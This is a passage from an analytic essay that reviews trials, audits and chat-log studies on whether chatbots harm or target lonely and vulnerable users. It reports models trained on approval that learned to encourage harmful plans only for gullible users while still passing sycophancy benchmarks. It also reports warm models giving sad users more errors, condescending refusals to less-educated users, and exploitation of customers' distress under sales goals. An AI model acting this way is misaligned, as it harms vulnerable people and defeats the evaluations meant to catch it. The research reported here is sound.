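Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned the model's behaviour. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and trained a *steering vector*, a direction in the numbers the model computes while it writes. Adding the vector makes the model more relationship-seeking. It jokes more, claims feelings and experiences of its own, and shows more interest in the user. Subtracting it makes the model colder and more formal:

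*steered state = ordinary state + λ × steering vector*

The researchers made five versions of Llama, from λ = −1 (coldest) to λ = +1 (warmest). They call λ the "dose", but it describes how the model behaves, not how much anyone uses it. They estimate that the median AI model released in 2025 behaves like Llama with λ at about 0.28, so ordinary products are somewhat warmer than unmodified Llama.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the trial. Because the researchers set the session length, a warmer model could do little to affect people by keeping them talking longer. The trial therefore comes close to measuring the effect of warmth when usage is held fixed, which Fang and colleagues' comparison of voice and text couldn't do.

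People became more attached to the warm models than to the cold ones. They reported more sadness when conversations ended (6 points more on a 100-point scale), felt better understood (10 points) and relied on the model slightly more (3 points). Attachment peaked at moderate warmth. Participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but the gap had narrowed to 4 points by the twentieth.

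Sadness at parting rose over the month while the feeling of being understood declined. The researchers see this as a separation of wanting from liking, which can occur in addiction. Some of the sadness may have come from the end of a month-long weekday routine, since it rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, and it also rose among users of cold models. But the end of the study can't easily explain all of the increase, because sadness rose more steeply with warm models.

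Despite these changes in attachment, Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health from four weeks of use. To study repeated use, they also ran a separate trial in which 1,506 people talked to the AI only once and returned a month later. These people came from the same pool, but unless participants were randomly assigned to one trial or the other, comparing the two trials gives weaker evidence than comparing models within one trial.

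#### The effect of the subject

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British political debates. Emotional conversations led to nearly 9 points more reliance than political ones, about three times the effect of a warm model compared with a cold one. They also raised people's comfort with disclosing personal information by almost 7 points. Both gaps grew over the month.

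Lonely or distressed people may talk to chatbots about emotional subjects more often, and the trial suggests that this alone would make them more dependent. A survey would then find more dependence among vulnerable users even if the chatbot treated everyone the same.

The researchers gave some participants a model that could use their earlier conversations, much like the memory feature in the Raine complaint. This had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. A few minutes of conversation each weekday may not give a model much useful information to draw on, so the result is weak evidence about someone who has confided in a chatbot for months.

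The warm versions were equally warm to every user, so if lonely participants had become more attached to them than other participants did, that would have been evidence that they were more susceptible to warmth, rather than that the chatbot targeted lonely people.

However, the trial suggests that a product could attract more use over time by making people want AI companionship, since participants assigned to relationship-seeking models became more interested in having it in future. A survey a year later might record such people as having chosen to use chatbots a lot, even though a product had helped create the wish. The ratings also suggest that a company that trains its models on approval collected after short conversations will tend to overestimate how much people like a very warm model after a month.

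### A companion chatbot or word games

A trial of whether chatbot use harms people needs a comparison group that doesn't use one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for 10 minutes a day. It found no significant effect of the chatbot on their social health or relationships after 21 days.

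With 183 people, the trial could reliably detect only fairly large effects. If the groups were equal in size, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.15 standard deviations of the outcome. An effect would have to be about 0.4 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, or about 0.3 if people's earlier answers explained half the variation in their later ones. The trial could easily have missed a harm or benefit of 0.1 standard deviations.

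Guingrich and Graziano also examined whether the chatbot affected some people more than others. Participants with a stronger desire for social connection were more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike, but lonelier participants were not. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported that the conversations had a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano write in the study's preprint that they had predicted that desire for connection would lead people to see the chatbot as human, which would in turn lead to a greater social impact.

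The trial doesn't establish that path as causal, because the researchers didn't assign people to see the chatbot as human. These hypotheses also concerned only the chatbot group, so the tests of them are observational and don't use the trial's randomised comparison. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a person may also be more inclined to believe that talking to it has changed their life.

Still, the finding bears on who counts as vulnerable. If the desire for connection matters more than loneliness, studies that measure only loneliness could miss some of the people chatbots affect most, such as those who have plenty of friends but want more connection. Some lonely people may not want more company from a machine.

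### Two weeks without AI

Trials that introduce people to a chatbot can't show much about people who have relied on one for years. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid existing users to stop. They recruited 625 Americans who mainly used ChatGPT and spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. They randomly assigned each person to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day.

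A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including those sent from their phones. Among those who finished the two weeks, 81% of the long-abstention group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully.

People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group (p = 0.028). If that p-value is two-sided, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.19. They also reported more social support and more frequent in-person interaction. Their emotional state and broader psychological well-being didn't change significantly.

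The evidence that they spent more time socialising is less clear. According to the abstract they did, but the average difference from the other group was not significant (p = 0.077). The gap between the groups did increase significantly from day to day.

#### Could dropout or expectations explain the effect?

Of the people who gave up AI for two weeks, 86% finished the study, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Money probably explains some of this difference, since full compliance paid $80 in the two-week group and $5.71 in the one-day group. About 37 more people dropped out of the one-day group than would have if both groups had dropped out at the same rate.

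Those missing people could bias the result if they were becoming less lonely than the people who stayed. Someone with a full social life might well stop answering surveys that pay little. If other dropouts were similar in both groups, the 37 people would have had to end up about 0.74 standard deviations less lonely than the rest of their group to create the whole effect of 0.10. That seems unlikely, but a difference half that size could account for half the effect. Zhao and colleagues weighted participants to allow for dropout and got estimates of similar size.

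The participants knew whether they were giving up AI, and some may have expected to feel better without it. The study had everyone abstain for at least a day, partly to even out these expectations. If people had just been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, or were pleased about the $80, we would also expect their reported mood to improve, but it didn't improve significantly.

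The study's size is another reason for caution. The researchers designed the study to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations and found one a third as large. Measuring loneliness several times made the estimate more precise, but a true effect of 0.10 would still have reached significance only about 60% of the time. When a study has limited power, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large. The researchers also used all the survey waves for their main analysis, although they had planned to compare the start with the end.

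#### Two weeks later

Two weeks after the trial, 442 people answered another survey. Those who had given up AI for two weeks were still less lonely than the other group, now by 0.16 standard deviations. The confidence interval, roughly 0.03 to 0.30, easily includes the earlier estimate, so this doesn't show that the benefit grew. Dropout was still uneven, with 76% of the long-abstention group answering compared with 66% of the other group.

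It's unclear why the difference lasted. These people said they were using AI less than the others, but among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups didn't differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. Perhaps asking friends for help had become a habit during the two weeks. The records also cover only 326 people and vary a lot, so a real reduction could have failed to reach statistical significance.

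#### What the chatbot replaced

For 84% of participants, productivity was the most common reason for using ChatGPT, or tied for most common. Only 3.2% of the topics in the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Harmful replies to lonely people are therefore unlikely to explain the effect.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT was replacing small everyday interactions between people. When asked how their social lives had changed, 19% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks described seeking out more interaction. About 8% said they had turned to people for help they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe. Others mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, which could also result from giving up any time-consuming website.

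The researchers estimated that more time socialising after one week explained a small part of the later fall in loneliness, and that greater satisfaction with social life explained somewhat more. These analyses were exploratory, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to socialise more, so people who were becoming less lonely for another reason may also have started to enjoy company more.

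This kind of harm isn't included in the formula for expected harm because it doesn't depend on bad replies. A chatbot could give someone a perfect recipe every time and still leave them lonelier because they no longer call their mother for one.

#### Daily use and years of use

If AI makes people lonelier in proportion to how much they use it, people who use it most each day should benefit most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues found no sign of this. The estimated effect of stopping changed by 0.002 with daily use (p = 0.965). But participants reported their own daily use, which makes the measure imprecise, and everyone in the trial already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The trial can't rule out a moderate difference between fairly heavy and very heavy users.

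Giving up AI lowered loneliness more for people with older ChatGPT accounts (a difference of −0.109, p = 0.021). If this is the change per standard deviation of account age, as seems likely, the estimated reduction was about 0.21 for people whose accounts were one standard deviation older than average and about zero for those whose accounts were one standard deviation newer.

One explanation is that ChatGPT gradually replaces other people in someone's routines, and that this depends more on years of use than on hours per day. Another is that early users were already different, and may, for example, work in jobs where it's easy to ask colleagues for help once ChatGPT is gone. The trial randomised who gave up AI but not who opened an account in 2023, so it can't separate these explanations.

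The researchers looked at how the effect varied with use but not with vulnerability, so we don't know whether the lonelier participants benefited more. The trial probably also left out some of the most dependent people, because participants had to accept $40 a week to stop using AI, and someone who thinks of ChatGPT as their only friend might refuse.

### What the trials say about harm from use

| Trial | What the researchers assigned | Length of the intervention | Main result |
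|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or one of two voices, and type of conversation | Four weeks | No significant difference between conditions |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth of the model, subject and memory | Four weeks | More attachment to warm models, but no discernible benefit to psychosocial health |
| Guingrich and Graziano | A companion chatbot or word games | 21 days | No significant effect on social health or relationships |
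| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or one day without AI | Two weeks | Loneliness 0.10 standard deviations lower after 14 days |

The trials conflict less than the table might suggest. Guingrich and Graziano's trial was too small to detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. Fang and colleagues' trial could also have missed such an effect if its loneliness scores had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, because its threshold of 0.084 points would then be about 0.12 standard deviations. It also had no group without a chatbot in which to look for such an effect.

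Comparing the trials also gives a rough test of whether the minutes people chose to spend made them lonelier. If each daily minute caused a 0.011-point rise in loneliness, even at higher use, giving up 15 minutes a day would lower loneliness by about 0.17 points, or 0.24 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues' participants gave up at least that much, and their loneliness fell by 0.10, with an upper limit of about 0.19. This suggests that self-selection accounts for part of the link in Fang and colleagues' data. The evidence is weak because the participants differed, two weeks may be too short to undo the effects of long use, and each extra minute may do less harm as use rises.

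If these numbers hold up, I think that ordinary chatbot use has at most a small average effect on loneliness over a few weeks, and that any effect on established users is more likely to be harmful than helpful.

 Two weeks without AI is the only one of the four interventions that significantly changed loneliness, and that result needs replication.

These trials are weak evidence about the harms alleged in the lawsuits. Adam Raine allegedly used ChatGPT for hours a day, while participants in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged a few minutes. Severe harms are also too rare for trials of this size to detect reliably. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT users, we would expect fewer than one such person among 981 participants and one or two among 2,028.

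The trials also don't test whether a model singles out vulnerable people, because none of them randomly assigned signs of vulnerability and compared the replies. Fang and colleagues come closest to having the data, with more than 300,000 messages from people whose loneliness they measured at the start. They could compare how often lonely participants and others received harmful replies, but a difference might come from what each group talked about, particularly in the open-ended conversations.

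## Experiments on whether models treat vulnerable users differently

Researchers can test for targeting by writing the users' messages themselves and examining the replies. This is more direct than surveys, panel studies and trials, which measure what happens to people, and it rules out self-selection. In some experiments, researchers train a model and check whether it starts to treat users differently. In others, called audits, they send a finished model messages that differ only in what they reveal about the writer, and compare the replies.

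### Training a model on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, the role of a therapy chatbot. Each simulated user sent one message about a temptation such as gambling, drinking, theft or violence, and the model replied once. Each message came with a short profile of the user's age, job, history and character traits, like the notes a product with a memory feature might keep.

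Another copy of the same model played the user and rated the reply from 1 to 10. Training then went in rounds:

1. The chatbot replied to a batch of users.
2. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
3. They adjusted the chatbot to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.
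4. They repeated this with the adjusted chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

Some of the users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful plans. In the main runs, their profiles implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other users' profiles described them as independent, and these users didn't reward encouragement in the same way.

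The model behaved well before training. Trained only on gameable users, it learned within a few rounds to encourage whatever the user was tempted to do. In one example, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards considers selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy more cards. The trained model calls the plan clever and suggests how to hide it.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving the other users appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading as the share of gameable users shrank. To illustrate it, the researchers gave the model two profiles that differed only in the user's character traits, and it treated the two users differently.

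This is targeting as defined here, and it is optimised targeting because training on approval produced it. Each user sent one message and received one reply, so heavier use can't explain why the gullible users got worse replies.

The selective model also scored no differently from the model before training on two standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one for toxic language. Such tests include no sign that the user is gullible. Even a test that included gullible users in their true proportion could easily miss the problem, because giving harmful replies to all of them and nobody else would raise the overall rate of harmful replies by only 2 percentage points.

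### Why reward favours telling users apart

An invented set of ratings shows why training would produce this behaviour:

| Reply | Rating from a gameable user | Rating from any other user |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages the harmful plan | 9 | 2 |
| Gives sound advice | 5 | 8 |

If 2% of users are gameable, a model that gives everyone sound advice gets an average rating of 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.94. A model that encourages everyone gets 2.14. A model that encourages only the gameable users gets 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02, the highest average possible.

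The selective model's advantage over sound advice for everyone is 0.02 × (9 − 5) = 0.08 points. This advantage is tiny and shrinks as gameable users become rarer, but it never reaches zero while any remain. Training only for higher ratings therefore always rewards telling the two groups apart, provided that the messages or profiles contain some clue.

Using only the most extreme ratings may have made the gain easier to find. If the researchers ranked all conversations together, gameable users could have supplied up to about a third of the thumbs-up examples, because 2% is about a third of one-sixteenth (6.25%).

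Mistakes are costly, however. Encouraging a gameable user gains 4 points, while encouraging anyone else loses 6. If *q* is the chance that a particular user is gameable, given everything the model has to go on, encouragement pays when

*q × 4 > (1 − q) × 6*

which means when *q* is above 60%. With a clear enough clue, *q* can be close to 100% for a few people even if they are very rare. With a vague one, it also depends on how common gameable users are.

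### Vague clues and arbitrary ones

A profile that describes someone as gullible is an unusually clear clue. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with four other ways of distinguishing the users:

| Difference between gameable users and others | Result |
|---|---|
| Fairly clear wording in the message, with no profile | The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the original profiles |
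| Wording that was hard to interpret, with no profile | The model struggled to tell users apart after one message but had no trouble with two |
| Nothing in the opening message, so only the later conversation could differ | 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, and 20% of conversations with others |
| Favourite colour in the profile, red or blue | The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the original profiles |

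In the last variation, the model learned to treat people who liked red as gameable, without any description of vulnerability, because liking red was associated with approving of harmful replies. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have slowed learning by making the safety-trained model more careful. An audit that checks only how a chatbot responds to statements such as "I'm lonely" could therefore miss targeting based on some other detail that lonely people share.

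The third variation shows that targeting can also harm people outside the target group. When nothing distinguished users at the start, the model gave harmful replies in a fifth of its conversations with people who didn't reward such replies.

In these variations, half of the users were gameable. The researchers thus showed that a model can exploit gameable users when they are rare but the clues are clear, or when the clues are vague but such users are common. They didn't show that it can do so when the users are rare and the clues are vague, which is probably closer to a real product. The arithmetic above suggests that this would be harder.

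### What the simulation takes for granted

Simulated users rated all of these replies, and the researchers instructed some of them to approve of harmful encouragement. The experiments therefore show how training responds to that incentive, but they don't measure how many real people would give a thumbs up to a chatbot that encouraged them to steal or drink. Williams and colleagues argue that the number could be very small and still matter, given the result at 2%.

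Gameable users, the ones who reward bad replies, are also not necessarily vulnerable. A lonely person might resent encouragement to drink, and a cheerful, sociable one might love it. The experiment implies targeting of vulnerable people only to the extent that they are gameable.

The harm scoring may have exaggerated the contrast in the main runs. The researchers used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge harm, and noticed that for milder subjects such as overeating, it counted encouragement as harmful only if its input showed that the user was gullible. The same encouragement could therefore be scored as harmful for one user and harmless for another. This can't explain the whole result, because the gap between 75% and 20% comes from a variation that didn't describe anyone as gullible.

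The models were small, and newer ones have long since overtaken them. The same training also increased harmful behaviour in three models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters, but that comparison measured harm in general, not whether the models targeted particular users. A current model would probably be better at working out what kind of person it's talking to. It would also have had more safety training, and its developer would reward it for many things besides approval.

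Targeting of this kind is mainly a risk when a company trains a model on ratings from the people it talks to. Many companies instead pay people to compare replies, and the model usually has no information about who will judge it. It can learn what pleases those raters as a group, but not which of them are easy to win over.

### Agreement with everyone, or a response to sadness?

Many harmful replies do harm by agreeing with the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deception or illegal conduct.

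A chatbot that agrees too readily with everyone will do more harm to people who voice more harmful beliefs. Vulnerable users could then get harmful replies at a higher rate only because of what they wrote, as with the personal questions in the earlier example. To distinguish general agreement from a response to vulnerability, a researcher has to vary the stated belief and the user's vulnerability independently.

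In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations in a warmer style with the same content, then trained five models on the rewritten replies. They asked the original and warm versions of each model factual questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. They added a sentence about the user's feelings to some questions, a false belief ("I think the answer is London") to others, and both to the rest of the modified questions.

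Training models to be warmer raised their error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points when users only asked a question. The gap between the warm and original versions grew to 11.9 points when users also expressed sadness, but didn't change significantly when they expressed anger or happiness. The gap narrowed to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model.

An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), lists the accuracy of each model in each condition. Averaged over the five models, the error rates are:

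| | Question alone | With sadness | With a false belief | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 18.7% | 19.3% | 23.5% | 24.2% |
| Warm models | 25.4% | 30.6% | 32.1% | 38.9% |

The original models tended to agree with users in general and hardly responded to sadness. A user's false belief added 4.9 points to the models' error rate without sadness and 5.0 points with it, while sadness alone added 0.6 points.

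When the user expressed sadness without stating a belief, the sadness added 5.2 points to the warm models' error rate, so agreement with a belief can't be the reason. When the user did state a belief, sadness added 6.8 points, which suggests that it also made the models slightly more agreeable. The effect doesn't seem to come from adding just any sentence about feelings, since by the same calculation happiness added only 0.2 points and anger 2.1.

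But the average hides large differences between models. With no false belief, sadness had these effects:

| Model | Change in the original's error rate | Change in the warm version's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | −0.4 points | +12.4 points |
| Qwen-32B | +1.1 points | +12.3 points |
| Llama-70B | −0.1 points | +6.6 points |
| GPT-4o | +1.2 points | −0.7 points |
| Mistral-Small | +1.3 points | −4.6 points |

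Three of the five warm models made more mistakes for sad users than for others, so they meet the definition of targeting if a wrong answer counts as a harmful reply. The other two, the warm versions of GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, made more mistakes than the originals, but not more for sad users. GPT-4o is the only one of the five models that OpenAI sells as a commercial product.

The models that did show targeting were not rewarded for it, because they were trained on examples of a warm style rather than on approval. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, so a model trained on human writing may associate warmth with avoiding contradiction. They also trained three of the models on cold, terse versions of the same replies. The cold models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, so the training process itself is unlikely to have caused the warm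 models' errors.

Many developers make a chatbot warmer by instructing it rather than retraining it. The 2025 version of the study reports results for two models given such instructions. When users expressed sadness but no false belief, the error rate rose by 1.9 percentage points in Llama-70B and 2.1 in Qwen-32B, far less than after training. These increases are small, and Qwen-32B showed about half of its increase even without the instructions.

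Questions with one correct answer make errors easy to count, but a wrong answer to a trivia question is very different from the harms in the lawsuits. The researchers also acknowledge that messages combining sadness with a factual question may be rare in practice. However, companion apps may train on much more intimate conversations than these, which could make the effect stronger.

### Worse answers for people with less education

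The original models in the warmth study hardly responded to sadness, but unmodified models do respond to some other personal details. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B multiple-choice questions preceded by short user biographies, which varied in education, command of English and country of origin.

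On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the question came with a biography of a less educated user or a non-native speaker than when it came with no biography. Results were worst for users described as both. On 1,000 science questions, Claude's accuracy fell significantly for less educated users, while GPT-4's drop was small and not significant.

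Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused these users slightly less often than they refused questions without a biography.

Having little schooling doesn't make someone vulnerable in the sense used here, but the experiment is relevant because it shows that released models, without any special training by the researchers, can answer the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which the experiment tests. The first is that models may have absorbed human prejudice from their training data. The second is that raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe,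 so that a model learns to give less accurate answers to people who seem uninformed. This would resemble what happened with the gullible users, except that the raters were paid.

The biographies were also cruder than what most people would tell a chatbot. A language model wrote many of them, and the researchers warn that it may have produced caricatures, which could exaggerate the differences. The three models tested all date from 2024 or earlier.

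### When a business gives the model a goal

Models can also exploit vulnerability when instructed to. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied customer service assistants whose operators want to sell something. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, such as whether to accept a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher from an airline. They first recorded which option each of 15 models recommended without a sales goal, then instructed that model to get the customer to take the other one.

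Every vulnerable customer had a matched control. One wrote "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and the other "Money is not an issue for me right now", while the rest of the message stayed the same. Two language models then judged whether each reply used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to accept the operator's option. The researchers' measure of targeting is

*(rate with the goal − rate without it, for vulnerable customers) − (the same difference for controls)*

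The second half removes any increase that the goal produces for everyone. In the nine open models, the results with an openly stated goal were:

| The vulnerable customer's situation | Effect on the rate of exploitation |
|---|---|
| Very anxious and unable to think straight | +6.7 percentage points |
| Short of money | +10.4 points |
| Doesn't understand how these things work | −3.4 points |
| Has nobody to talk it through with | No detectable effect |

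The last row is the closest of the four to loneliness. When replies exploited it, they most often offered the chatbot as someone the customer could rely on. But overall, they exploited it no more often than the control statement about having family and friends to ask. Anxiety and lack of money did make a difference. Models therefore seem to respond less to vulnerability in general than to particular weaknesses that help with the task.

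Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or financial strain. The effects were largest in Google's newest Gemini model, at 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for financial strain. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever promoted the operator's option, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini promoted it 6.7 points less to users under financial strain than in the control condition. In one reply, GPT-5.4-mini advised a customer with little money not to pay for the seat selection that the operator wanted it to sell.

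The effect also depends on the instructions. When the operator told the open models to hide the goal and write like neutral advisers, distress no longer had an effect, but the effect of financial strain stayed at 10.2 points.

The researchers didn't count how often vulnerable people ended up with a worse deal. A model could promote the voucher equally often to a poor customer and a rich one, but mention money to the first and convenience to the second. This would count as targeting if using someone's hardship to pressure them is itself harmful, but not if the only harm is the bad recommendation. I think it should count, since someone in distress may find that pressure harder to resist, but the experiment didn't include customers whose reactions could confirm this.

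These effects show that many recent models will use signs of distress against a customer when doing so serves a goal. They aren't evidence of optimised targeting, because even the clearest of them came from an operator's instruction. The two audits described earlier found that models treated vulnerable users differently even without a sales goal, though some of those differences looked like extra care.

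### How heavy use could feed targeting

Self-selection could also lead to targeting, so both explanations could be true. If vulnerable people use a chatbot more, they have more chances to rate its replies, and a company that trains on those ratings may give their preferences disproportionate weight. None of the experiments above tested this hypothesis.

The invented chatbot from the first worked example shows how this could work. It has 100 vulnerable users who each send 50 messages a day and 900 other users who each send 10. For simplicity, every message describes a risky plan, every reply gets a rating, and vulnerable users rate replies like the gameable users in the earlier table. The only clue that a user is vulnerable is a despairing tone, which appears in 40% of vulnerable users' messages and 10% of other users' messages.

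| Ratings a day on replies to despairing messages | If vulnerable users sent 10 messages each | If they send 50 each |
|---|---|---|
| From vulnerable users | 400 | 2,000 |
| From other users | 900 | 900 |
| Share from vulnerable users | 31% | 69% |
| Average rating for encouragement | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Average rating for sound advice | 7.1 | 5.9 |

If vulnerable people use the chatbot as much as everyone else, sound advice earns the higher rating, and training would favour it for everybody. If they use it more, their share of the ratings on despairing messages passes the 60% threshold. Training would then favour encouragement for anyone who sounds despairing and sound advice for anyone who doesn't. Heavier use by vulnerable people is therefore enough, with nothing else changed, for training to favour targeting them.

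If vulnerable users supplied more than 60% of *all* ratings, encouraging everyone would score higher than advising everyone soundly, even if the model couldn't tell who was vulnerable. Training would then make the chatbot more agreeable to all users. Heavy use by vulnerable people can therefore push training toward targeting them or toward general agreeableness, depending on how well the model can identify them.

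Williams and colleagues expect that when a model can't reliably identify gameable users, its behaviour will depend on how common they are. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes developers repeatedly retraining models on new batches of user feedback, and finds that a small volume of malicious ratings from ordinary users can spread false information through a model's answers. However, those raters were trying to change the model, unlike lonely people who press thumbs up.

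Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known early cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. That fits the hypothesis, but those platforms include companion apps, which may attract more lonely users in the first place.

A company could easily prevent the effect by counting each user once or limiting how many ratings it takes from each person. Vulnerable users may also rate a smaller share of replies than others do, which would offset some of their heavier use. But if the company rewards total time spent in the app rather than ratings, heavy users count for more because they account for most of that time.

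Targeting doesn't require heavy use, though. In the experiment with gullible profiles, it emerged when only 2% of users were gullible and each sent a single message. By this arithmetic, extra ratings from heavy users matter most when the clues are vague. To find out whether those extra ratings have influenced a real chatbot, researchers would need a company's records of who rated which replies and how much weight training gave each person.

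## Conversation records from deployed chatbots

Companies that run chatbots usually keep records of the conversations, at least for a while. A test of targeting needs to count how many replies each person received and how many of those were harmful, and these records contain both. A researcher with access could calculate the rate of harmful replies for vulnerable users and compare it with the rate for everyone else. Surveys and trials of loneliness can't provide these rates, and audits with invented users don't capture what a chatbot writes to real people.

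### Calculating a rate for each group

The calculation takes four steps:

1. Decide who is vulnerable using only what people wrote before the replies under study, such as their first few messages.
2. Judge whether each reply is harmful without knowing which group the user belongs to.
3. Divide the harmful replies by all the replies the group received, including the ones about recipes and code.
4. Compare replies to similar requests, on the same topics and at the same point in a conversation.

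The first step avoids circular reasoning. If a chatbot wrongly tells a man with chest pain that he is dying, he may be in despair forty messages later. A researcher who classified him from the whole conversation would record a harmful reply to a vulnerable user, even though the reply may have caused his despair.

The second step is hard to carry out completely. A judge usually has to see the user's message to know whether the reply was harmful, and the user may say in it that they are alone. Researchers can delete that sentence, but a reply that begins with condolences still reveals the user's situation.

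None of the main log studies takes all four steps.

### Vulnerability ratings for Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues come closest, because they compared conversations by how vulnerable the user seemed. They sampled about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little bearing on the user's beliefs, values or decisions, leaving about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for the user's vulnerability and for three kinds of potential distortion. Potential distortion was more common the more vulnerable the user seemed.

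The result is a rate for each group, but it counts conversations instead of replies. The model also made both ratings from the same full transcript, so it could rate the man with the chest pain as vulnerable because of what the chatbot told him.

The distortion ratings also depend partly on what the user did. In the rating instructions, a "severe" rating for distorting reality involves a user who rarely pushes back, if at all, while one example of "none" includes a user questioning the chatbot's answer. Two people could receive the same bad reply, and the more trusting person's conversation could be rated worse. The scale for distorted actions measures how much users hand decisions to Claude, which someone in a crisis may do more readily whatever Claude writes. Some of the gradient may therefore reflect how vulnerable people behave.

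The first screening could have had the opposite effect, because a conversation with a contented user probably passed only if something else in it looked worrying. Contented users' conversations would then look worse than they are, and the gap between the groups would look too small, unless the researchers counted all the discarded conversations as having no vulnerable user.

#### Which conversations users liked

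The study also includes real user ratings, which provide evidence on whether training on approval would reward harmful replies. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values, and often regretted it, got a lower share than average.

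This suggests that the incentive in the experiment with gullible simulated users also exists among real people. But Sharma and colleagues didn't report whether vulnerable users were more likely than others to approve of distortion. If they were, targeting them would earn a chatbot more approval.

Anthropic also doesn't train Claude directly on raw ratings. It first trains a *preference model*, which scores possible replies, to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues used a model of this kind to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite distortion. This changed the share of distorting replies very little, so training Claude with such a model apparently wouldn't make it distort more or stop it from distorting.

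### Logs from people who reported delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses logs from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many of these people came from a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o where the model is known. The researchers defined 28 behaviours and used a Gemini model to label them in every message.

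The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. In 37.5%, they attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas. These per-reply rates cover only one group of users, and we don't know how often the same chatbots told contented users that their ideas were very significant. The researchers also left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the rates are bound to be higher than in ordinary use.

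The participants may not have been vulnerable in the sense used here. The study had no diagnoses or other measure of their health before they began using chatbots. If some were well at the start, a high rate of harmful replies to participants wouldn't show that vulnerable people receive such replies at a high rate.

Unlike the lawsuits, the study counts all the messages of certain kinds in its records, so it can report how often the chatbot gave harmful or helpful replies. Users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. For the 82 messages about violence toward others, a figure in the paper shows the chatbot encouraging violent thoughts in 33.3% of cases, but the text gives 17%. Either rate is alarming, but neither can show whether chatbots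 target vulnerable users, because people who aren't in crisis rarely send such messages.

*DelusionEval* (2026) tests newer models on transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals. It gives each model part of a conversation and checks what the model writes next. Current models still showed behaviours associated with delusional spirals. Using the same history for every model keeps the user's side constant, which makes the comparison fairer. Testing whether chatbots target vulnerable users would also require matching histories from users who don't seem vulnerable.

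### Who steers the conversation

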